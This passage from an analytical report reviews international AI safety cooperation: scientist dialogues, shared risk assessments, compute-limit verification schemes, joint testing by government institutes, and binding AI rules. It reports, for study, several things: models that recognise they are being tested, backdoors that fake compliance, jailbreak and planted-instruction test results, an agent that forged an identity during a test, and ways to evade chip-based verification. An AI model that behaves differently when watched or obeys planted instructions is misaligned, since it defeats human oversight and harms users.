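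The American and Chinese leaders' most important commitment in this period was their November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of the five red lines covers this, so it is hard to credit the dialogues with the agreement. So far there is evidence that the dialogues led to contact and shared vocabulary, mostly on the Chinese side, but no evidence that they contributed to a binding agreement.

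### Two shared assessments

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a joint assessment of the science. Bengio chaired it, and Britain provided the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The experts had full discretion over the text, so no government could delete a sentence, as governments can in the IPCC. But unlike IPCC reports, it has not been accepted by any government, which makes it easier for diplomats to ignore.

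The International AI Safety Report published two short updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November, because the evidence was changing too fast for a yearly report.

They sorted the risks into three groups, which IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as lost jobs. They agreed that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that AI's scientific abilities have raised the threat of biological weapons. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair, reports their warning that testing models before release is getting harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Muffled nuclear tests posed a similar problem for verification because they were harder to detect.

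The experts recorded their sharpest disagreement over loss of control. In the 2025 edition, some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought the harm would be severe enough to justify attention. They also disagreed about how fast capabilities would advance. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped people with such different views write it together.

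The Singapore Consensus deals with what researchers should study next. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), followed a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website. They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

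A second meeting in May 2026 updated the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It estimated that downloadable models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Its urgent topics include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify human oversight when developers use AI to supervise other AI.

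The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Nobody from the American institute is listed. The text contains little open dissent. Contributors had little need to voice it, because a researcher who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still support research into it. Casper and Mindermann say that competitors lose little or nothing by sharing this work, and describe the document as a scientific consensus, not a policy one.

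Across these efforts, broader groups asked less of governments. The two dozen signatories in Beijing wanted enforceable bans. The roughly 100 contributors in Singapore agreed on research topics, and Bengio's team, with advisers from 29 countries, recommended no policies.

### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

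The panel must summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, without telling governments what to do. Its first summary was due at the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments gave top priority to building their own AI capacity. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

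The panel is more representative than Bengio's team, and poorer countries have more reason to trust it. Its weakness is that the United States, one of the two decisive states, voted against its membership, whereas the country had at least helped to design the IPCC.

### Which research can rivals share?

A government that wants to cooperate still has to decide what it can safely discuss with a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) offered the most systematic answer.

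Rivals have shared strategic technology for several reasons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Rivals also cooperate to reduce uncertainty about each other or to share the cost of large projects such as the International Space Station.

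AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology it is meant to make safer. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it less likely to give harmful answers but also makes it more useful. The paper identifies four risks:

- the work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere;
- it could help a rival catch up;
- it could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid;
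- it could give a rival the chance to do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

The authors then judged four kinds of research against these risks.

| Risk | Verification methods | Shared protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities everywhere | unlikely, since the aim is to confirm a claim | low, since they write down existing knowledge | possible, since tools have many uses | mostly indirect, if developers train for the test |
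| Helps a rival catch up | avoidable if checks cover only agreed facts | minimal | limited, since both sides can use it | possible, if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance |
| Exposes secrets | possible, about chips or data centre security | avoidable, by leaving out sensitive subjects | possible, if it builds on national systems | high for cyber or weapons tests |
| Allows direct harm | a backdoor could fake compliance | no access to systems, but states may bend standards their way | misuse of computers, hidden tampering | access to models and test systems |

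Protocols, meaning written procedures such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights, were assessed favorably because experts can agree on them without giving others access to their own systems. Verification was also assessed favorably because it can be limited to a single question. For example, an inspector can confirm how much computing a company used without learning how the model works. Similarly, countries in the Open Skies Treaty let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

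The ranking seems right for protocols but a little generous to verification. Inspectors in a data centre could learn a lot about its defences, and the designers of a verification system have a motive to leave themselves a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people to find flaws, which should help but would not expose every flaw in a chip. They compare risks without measuring benefits. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have ranked the areas differently.

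Still, the argument is awkward for the safety institutes, whose joint work has consisted largely of evaluations. It implies that rivals may find evaluation work much harder to share than research on verification, which a binding agreement would need anyway.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose two governments agree that no company will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model without permission. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check such a limit. It relies on the fact that large training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In simplified form it has six steps:

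1. Chip makers report every advanced chip they sell, and governments keep a register of where the chips are.
2. While a chip is working, its built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint, known as a hash, is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes but does not reveal the model.
3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals.
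4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and read their fingerprints. The developer has to show which training run each one belongs to.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of that run. If the record is genuine, starting from one saved copy and using the same data should produce the next copy.
6. The inspectors add up the computing in the whole record and compare it with the limit.

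A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a company could do it in 100 days with 29,000 chips. If the country has a million registered chips, the secret run would use 2.9% of them. Inspectors who check 100 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run (1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰). That is far above the one-third needed in the simple race described earlier.

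But the calculation assumes that every chip is on the register and that the fingerprints have not been faked. If the company runs the model on 29,000 smuggled chips, the chance of detection falls to zero. A company could also use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long. That would cut the chance of detection in a single inspection to about 25%, though inspectors would have nearly three years to come back.

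Other parts of the scheme remain unproven. The chip's software has to withstand tampering by an owner with full physical access and a strong motive to alter it. Bucknall and colleagues called methods for checking computing nascent and thought they might need a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Repeating a calculation on many chips does not give exactly the same result each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences in which a cheat might hide something. The two sides would also need computers that neither could rig, the problem that held up the information barrier for nuclear warheads. The American and Chinese governments are not known to have tested such a system together, so nobody has good estimates of its detection and false alarm rates.

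Even perfect enforcement would limit only the amount of computing. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and some methods improve a finished model by giving it more time to work on each question. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the ozone treaty suggests that they should agree in advance on how to do so.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that so many proposals start with chips because computing is physical and countable, although it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings they used under a 1987 treaty to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No equivalent reading shows whether an AI model is dangerous, and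 researchers who study the internal workings of models have not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

### Do these scientists form an epistemic community?

The same people appear in most of these projects. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Saad Siddiqui, joint first author of the paper on cooperation between rivals, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. Bengio and Sören Mindermann were among his co-authors, and Mindermann was later a lead writer in Singapore. Repeated meetings and a shared membership are what Cross expected of a cohesive group. The overlap also means that a politician should not count these documents as independent confirmations of one another.

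This group meets most of Haas's definition. Its members want to prevent catastrophe, believe that advanced AI could cause one, and share a set of policies. They agree much less on the criteria for weighing evidence. AI researchers do not yet agree on what result would show that a model is safe, or that the danger is small.

AI researchers as a whole clearly lack the shared causal beliefs and policy goals of an epistemic community. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed fears that AI will escape human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI would spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies, and that governments should therefore build resilience instead of restricting who may develop it. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 38% and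 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Haas's distinction between economists, who form a profession, and Keynesians, who form a school within it, fits the dialogues quite well. Their core participants belong to one school within a divided profession, so governments that dislike their advice will easily find well-qualified critics.

Company ties are another reason for doubt. Signatories of IDAIS statements have included an Anthropic researcher, an adviser to xAI, Zhipu's chief executive and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. The usual reply is that companies hold much of the evidence, so participants would learn less without them. These people also signed demands that would cost their employers money. The signatories in Beijing, for example, asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.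 That reduces the doubt somewhat, but signing itself costs nothing, and a large company may welcome expensive rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. A better test would be whether a signatory's company accepted an audit it could fail.

The Chinese participants' closeness to the state raises a similar question. Fu Ying, who signed several of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for a think tank under China's industry ministry, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as government-backed. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that some of the country's leading AI thinkers built the China AI Safety and Development Association. A Chinese planning official said publicly in July 2025 that its founders had acted "with the support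 of the government".

An American official could reasonably suspect that such people would not sign anything Beijing opposed. But the same ties give them access to decision-makers, which many expert groups have lacked. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were no more independent, and Western governments still learned something from them. Officials from Singapore and the OECD have also signed IDAIS statements, so doubts about independence are not limited to the Chinese signatories.

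Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua, wants scientists to design checks that do not reveal model weights or trade secrets. She accepts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that verification cannot remove politics, because somebody still has to choose the red lines and supply the test data.

The dialogues have been less successful at reaching Washington. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no session with senior American officials like the ones in Beijing and Shanghai. Any agreement would need both governments. The official dialogue on AI that the US and China announced in September 2026 may give the scientists' proposals a more direct route to the US government.

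## The network of government AI safety institutes, 2023 to July 2026

The scientists in the dialogues could only recommend testing advanced AI models, but some governments were already setting up bodies to do it. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore and Canada followed in 2024. The European Union's AI Office did similar work but was also a regulator.

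At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes first met as a network that November, in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement but took part in the network only through the EU, and Kenya was new. The network's mission statement described its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and no member had power over another.

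The meeting produced a joint statement on assessing risks and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet on the launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. The members also had the results of a first joint test to discuss.

### What advocates hoped the institutes would do

Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the members work on standards, testing and information sharing. Several AI companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they would take as their models became more capable. There was little agreement on what a good framework should contain, and Adan and colleagues hoped the institutes could work that out. They wanted to leave aside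 how much risk was acceptable, which they considered mainly a question of values.

An institute might keep its results to itself because a company that voluntarily lets one government test its model may stop doing so if nine others will see the findings. Results about cyberattacks or weapons may also be national secrets.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, described how this work could become legally binding. Technical standards are usually voluntary, but a law or regulation can make them mandatory by referring to them. Fort thought the institutes could respond to new developments faster than the established standards bodies, which typically revise a standard every five years. She proposed that different groups of countries write different standards. Like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds, while a group that included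 the United States and China could start with a less contentious subject, such as incident response plans.

No Chinese body belonged to the Network, so Australian researchers reviewed the Mandarin answers in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, and suggested a lesser form of membership for Chinese universities and research organisations. The Network did not adopt the suggestion, and in July 2026 it still had the same ten members.

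The most ambitious plan for the institutes came in March 2025. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty with roughly these steps:

1. The institutes set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, and revise it over time.
2. Any developer above the threshold has to accept audits of its model, its security and its management.
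3. The institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
4. If the institutes conclude that the risk is unacceptable, the member states make sure that development pauses.

This would turn a group with no formal powers into something like an international licensing authority. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differed even on the first step, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

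The third and fourth steps depend on tests that can support such a decision. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot, and cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations do not certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Such a test is therefore more useful for clearing a model than for justifying a pause.

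Even with better tests, an institute might get full access only to models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results, which they are unlikely to do unless they trust its methods. This is a good reason for joint testing, but joint testing does not help with China, which Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need.

### Three joint testing exercises

The members published the results of three exercises in nine months.

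| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | four unnamed models |
| Languages | up to 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Main tasks | school mathematics, reading, general knowledge | harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, hacking | fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |
| Main scoring method | comparison with known answers | another AI model, checked by people | two other AI models and people; automatic checks for hacking |
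| American role | joint leader | helped with the analysis | not listed as a participant |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on a model that anyone could download. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got a score of 89.9% and the United States got 96.4%.

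The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers to find out why. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the causes were the limit on answer length and how a program extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers on the standard set of 1,319 problems.

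Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 95% on a test of dangerous knowledge. With scores like these, the American run would have triggered the safeguards, but Singapore's first run and the British run, which scored 94.8%, would not have.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different amounts of help, so debugging could not remove the differences in their scores. The British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team refined its instructions, asked the model to reason first, and scored 82.7. All three scores are valid, but they suit different purposes. A regulator worried about what a determined criminal could get out of a model would probably prefer the American approach, while a company choosing a model for ordinary customers might learn more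 from basic instructions. This is close to the choice between standards X and Y described earlier, which experts can settle if they first agree on what the test is for.

### Judging answers in ten languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. A third AI model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language then checked its marks.

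*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks. In a separate run by the Japanese institute, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed most of this weakness.

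The Japanese results also show how much the marks depend on who gives them. These marks are for 400 answers from each model to one set of prompts.

| | Unacceptable according to the judge | Unacceptable according to people | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 (10%) | 81 (20%) | 40 |
| Model 2 | 11 (3%) | 30 (8%) | 19 |

If a rule allowed at most 15% unacceptable answers, Model 1 would pass with the judge's marks and fail with the human ones. A regulator could not correct for the judge's leniency with a single multiplier, because the true count of unacceptable answers, if the people were right, was about 2.0 times the judge's count for Model 1 and 2.7 times for Model 2. The judge did put the two models in the right order, and it never rejected an answer that people accepted.

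That last result may be too good, because the reviewers could see the judge's marks before giving their own, and some may have deferred to them. The institutes mostly had only one or a few reviewers for each language, and in Korea the same reviewer sometimes changed a mark on a second reading.

The most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as enough. Translation caused other problems. The English version of one prompt used the word "forge" for handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Some reviewers found a prompt harmless under their own law. For example, a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not violate copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless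 only because they were irrelevant to the question.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which summarised the exercise for the Paris summit, warned against treating the results as evidence that either model was unsafe or fit for release. The warning was sensible, but the proposed treaty would require the institutes to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

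### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that can plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. In one part, led by Singapore, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in every language, using simulated tools. The right behaviour depended on the task:

- If a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, the agent passed only if it refused outright.
- If the task was harmless but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data, the agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction.
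- If the task was harmless but risky, the agent had to notice the risk. One user asked an agent to post several messages, one of which contained a password.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are not directly comparable with the more reassuring ones from the second exercise, because here an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. A low pass rate can therefore reflect dangerous behaviour, incompetence or both, and an incompetent agent may become more dangerous as it improves. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so most of the differences between languages are too small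 to be informative.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that human reviewers and judge models disagreed more often than before, on 23% of tasks for one judge model and 28% for the other. Some agents started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user for more details. The reviewers marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judge models passed it because the agent had not finished. Part of the increase may come from a better procedure, since this time the organisers kept the judge models' marks off the reviewers' main sheet.

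Sometimes the agents recognised that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to fill in an official application, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know whether the agent would have done the same for a real fraudster.

In the other part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office had two further agents attempt hacking puzzles. They varied the instructions, tools and other settings, most of which made little difference. The choice of test mattered far more. With the same settings, one agent solved about 68% of the puzzles in a set called InterCode and about 11% of those in a harder set, Cybench. A limit on "hacking ability" would therefore have to specify the test used to measure it.

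Some failures were as mundane as the typing errors in the seismologists' 1984 trial. One puzzle told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The reporting also contained a mistake. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when a setting made its output more random and that Model F was hardly affected, but the British summary swaps the two models.

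### New names and a different purpose

The Network's future was in doubt almost from the start. A week after the San Francisco meeting, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported concerns that the American institute might not survive and signs that Britain would not force developers to hand over models for testing.

Both institutes continued under new names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new task was to improve the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The Network also dropped "safety" from its name when it met in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International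 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Two months later the members published eight areas of consensus, which are listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are general principles of good measurement, such as deciding in advance what a test is for, describing methods so that others can repeat them, reporting uncertainty and taking account of different languages. The members had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, or on how much to publish when a method might help someone draw out a dangerous ability.

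The American account of the same document was more political. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American institute took part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also said that much of the consensus reflected the institute's own work, including draft guidance it had just released for comment.

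In July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, they completed their first best practice document. It builds on the American draft and covers automated tests, in which a program or another AI model does the scoring. The main technical rules in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* are these:

- Define what the test measures before running it, and avoid tests so easy that the best models all score about the same.
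- Score every model's answers in the same way. Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
- Choose prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final test.
- Check a judge model's marks against human marks on a representative sample.
- Repeat each question several times where the budget allows, and report the uncertainty.
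- Keep complete records of inputs, outputs, settings and the exact version of the model, and read some of them to look for errors or cheating.
- Report any sign that a model has recognised the test as a test.

The rule about separate questions guards against accidentally overstating a model's ability. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on a test of 100 questions. Chance moves each score by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this bias, though the result is less precise if there are few of them.

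Many of the rules address problems that appeared in the exercises. The first exercise lacked common scoring settings, and the second used a judge that missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers. This is decent evidence that the institutes learned from the joint work, although a good statistician could have written several of the rules in 2023.

### Retreat or groundwork

The document's omissions support the view that the Network has retreated from safety. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the main subject of the second exercise, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents, the subject of the third. It also leaves out studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and guidance on interpreting results. An auditor under the proposed treaty would need nearly all of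 these omitted elements.

The intended readers have also changed. The members wrote the document for third-party evaluators, to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. It includes no guidance on what any government should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A more favourable reading is that the Network has concentrated on the measurements that any agreement would need. Governments cannot enforce a threshold if a change in the permitted length of an answer moves a score by six points. The work also changed less than the names did. Even when every name still included "safety", the organisers of the first exercise chose ordinary mathematics and reading tests because they wanted to compare methods, not to produce safety findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) described the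 aim of the third exercise in much the same way.

The neutral name probably also helped keep the United States in the Network, since its government had turned against international AI regulation. But in antitrust policy, the United States had promoted a network as an alternative to a treaty. Its participation in the Network is therefore weak evidence that it is interested in an agreement.

The favourable reading seems right about the quality of the Network's work, and the critical one about its direction. The Network has made progress on the easiest part of the problem, getting different laboratories to measure a capability in the same way. It has done much less to establish which capabilities matter and what scores should cause concern. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, particularly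 on agents. If that guidance covers dangerous capabilities and how to interpret results, the charge of retreat will be harder to sustain.

### Comparison with the seismologists' trials

The joint testing exercises differ in several ways from the trials that prepared the nuclear test ban.

| | Test-ban seismologists | The institutes' Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | design a worldwide monitoring system | improve and align methods of testing |
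| Rivals inside | the United States, the Soviet Union and later China | the United States but not China |
| Common instruments | agreed data formats, later a single data centre | shared testing software, later written guidance |
| Access to evidence | governments controlled the stations and supplied the data | mostly models that anyone can download; companies control the rest |
| Link to negotiators | reported to the conference that negotiated the treaty | reports to its members, with no treaty talks to inform |

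The Network does best on shared testing tools. British and Singaporean staff had already written testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, that the other institutes could use at once. The institutes ran three exercises in less than a year, while the seismologists took seven years to get from their first large trial to their second. The institutes could move quickly because testing a downloaded model requires no new stations or international cables.

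Neither the seismologists nor the institutes had to decide whether an agreement was a good idea, which probably made cooperation easier for both. But the seismologists' mandate described a finished product, so they could measure their progress against it even when no government was negotiating. Nobody has asked the institutes to design any system for checking compliance, and they have not tried to do so in their exercises.

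Evidence is harder to get in AI. Unlike an underground explosion, a model on a company's own computers sends no signal across borders. The institutes avoided this problem by testing mostly downloadable models, which were convenient for comparing methods but usually not the most capable. In late 2024 the British and American institutes did jointly test unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' consent. Such access is easy to lose, and by 2026 British access to American models was in dispute.

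The institutes could also run a trial that was very difficult for the seismologists. The organisers could give a model a hidden dangerous ability, mix it with ordinary models, and see how many teams found it. This would produce estimates of the detection and false alarm rates on which any verification system depends, though a model that hides an ability by itself may be harder to catch than one that somebody has prepared. None of the three exercises included such a trial, which would be a more useful next step towards an agreement than another comparison of scores on public tests.

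China's absence matters most if the aim is a treaty. Because Soviet scientists took part in the seismic trials, neither side could easily dismiss the results as the other's invention. A Chinese official has no comparable reason to trust a method that ten other governments developed, especially when one of them describes its purpose as countering authoritarian influence. Some Chinese laboratories will probably copy the published rules anyway, but they will not have seen or helped fix the errors that led to those rules.

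There are no treaty talks for the Network's methods to inform, so the methods are more likely to gain legal force in the way Fort described, when regulators refer to them in their own rules. Of the ten members, the EU's AI Office is best placed to do that.

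## Expert drafting and the first binding rules on AI, 2019 to 2026

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act of 2024. In the same year the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a treaty on AI. These are the main binding texts on AI that several countries share, though China and a few other countries have binding national rules. Experts helped prepare both texts. AI safety researchers contributed little to the treaty but a good deal to the EU's rules for the most capable models.

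### A treaty prepared mainly by lawyers

In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs what followed, partly from interviews with participants. Governments voted in the committee, while companies, academics and campaign groups could contribute text. In December 2020 the committee recommended a new binding treaty to complement the existing voluntary principles. A year later it published a list of possible elements, which became the basis for the treaty.

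The committee therefore clearly contributed to the treaty, but the case that the treaty depended on the committee is weaker. Ministers had already made AI a priority in July 2019, and PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, called for a binding instrument while the committee was still working.

A second committee negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the final session names mostly lawyers, diplomats and officials from justice and digital ministries. Four of the seven Americans came from the Justice Department. The list includes nobody from the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments had announced four months earlier. Google, Meta and Microsoft had places but sent no one. Hoxtell found that companies had realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

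The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to offer remedies to people whose rights AI significantly affects. It contains no technical test or threshold, so safety researchers would have had little to measure, and the text shows little of their influence. The Council of Europe's official commentary (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among several texts that inspired the negotiators. The treaty's clearest technical borrowing is its definition of an AI system, which comes from the OECD.

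### How the exemptions came about

The main disputes were about whom the treaty would bind. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. The United States would accept binding rules only for governments and for companies acting on their behalf. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI, and the Biden administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

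The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then exempt their security services. EU member states insisted on leaving it out, as they had in the AI Act.

Each side got the exemption it wanted:

- Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it leaves out national defence altogether.
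- Research and development is outside the treaty if the system is not yet available for use and the testing does not threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The official commentary says these can be voluntary.

The last point is a little stronger than a full exemption, since every government has to do something about corporate risks, but a code of conduct would probably be enough. Technical evidence had little bearing on either dispute, because both sides were defending what they could get approved at home.

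The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. To come into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so all three member ratifications were still missing. Even if four more countries had ratified the treaty immediately, it could not have come into force before February 2027, because it requires a wait of at least three months after the fifth ratification.

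China took no part in negotiating the treaty. The treaty will probably change little for companies in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to them through the AI Act.

### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU also began with an expert group. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI, and in April 2019 they published ethics guidelines. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that after industry members objected, the group dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. Social scoring is among the uses that the AI Act later banned, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*.

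The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this look inadequate. A year later France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow a code of conduct, initially without penalties. France and Germany had promising developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The final law instead imposed binding duties, with a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them.

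The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 2,900 chips could do that in 100 days. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Since August 2025, a company that puts such a model on the EU market has had to:

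- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
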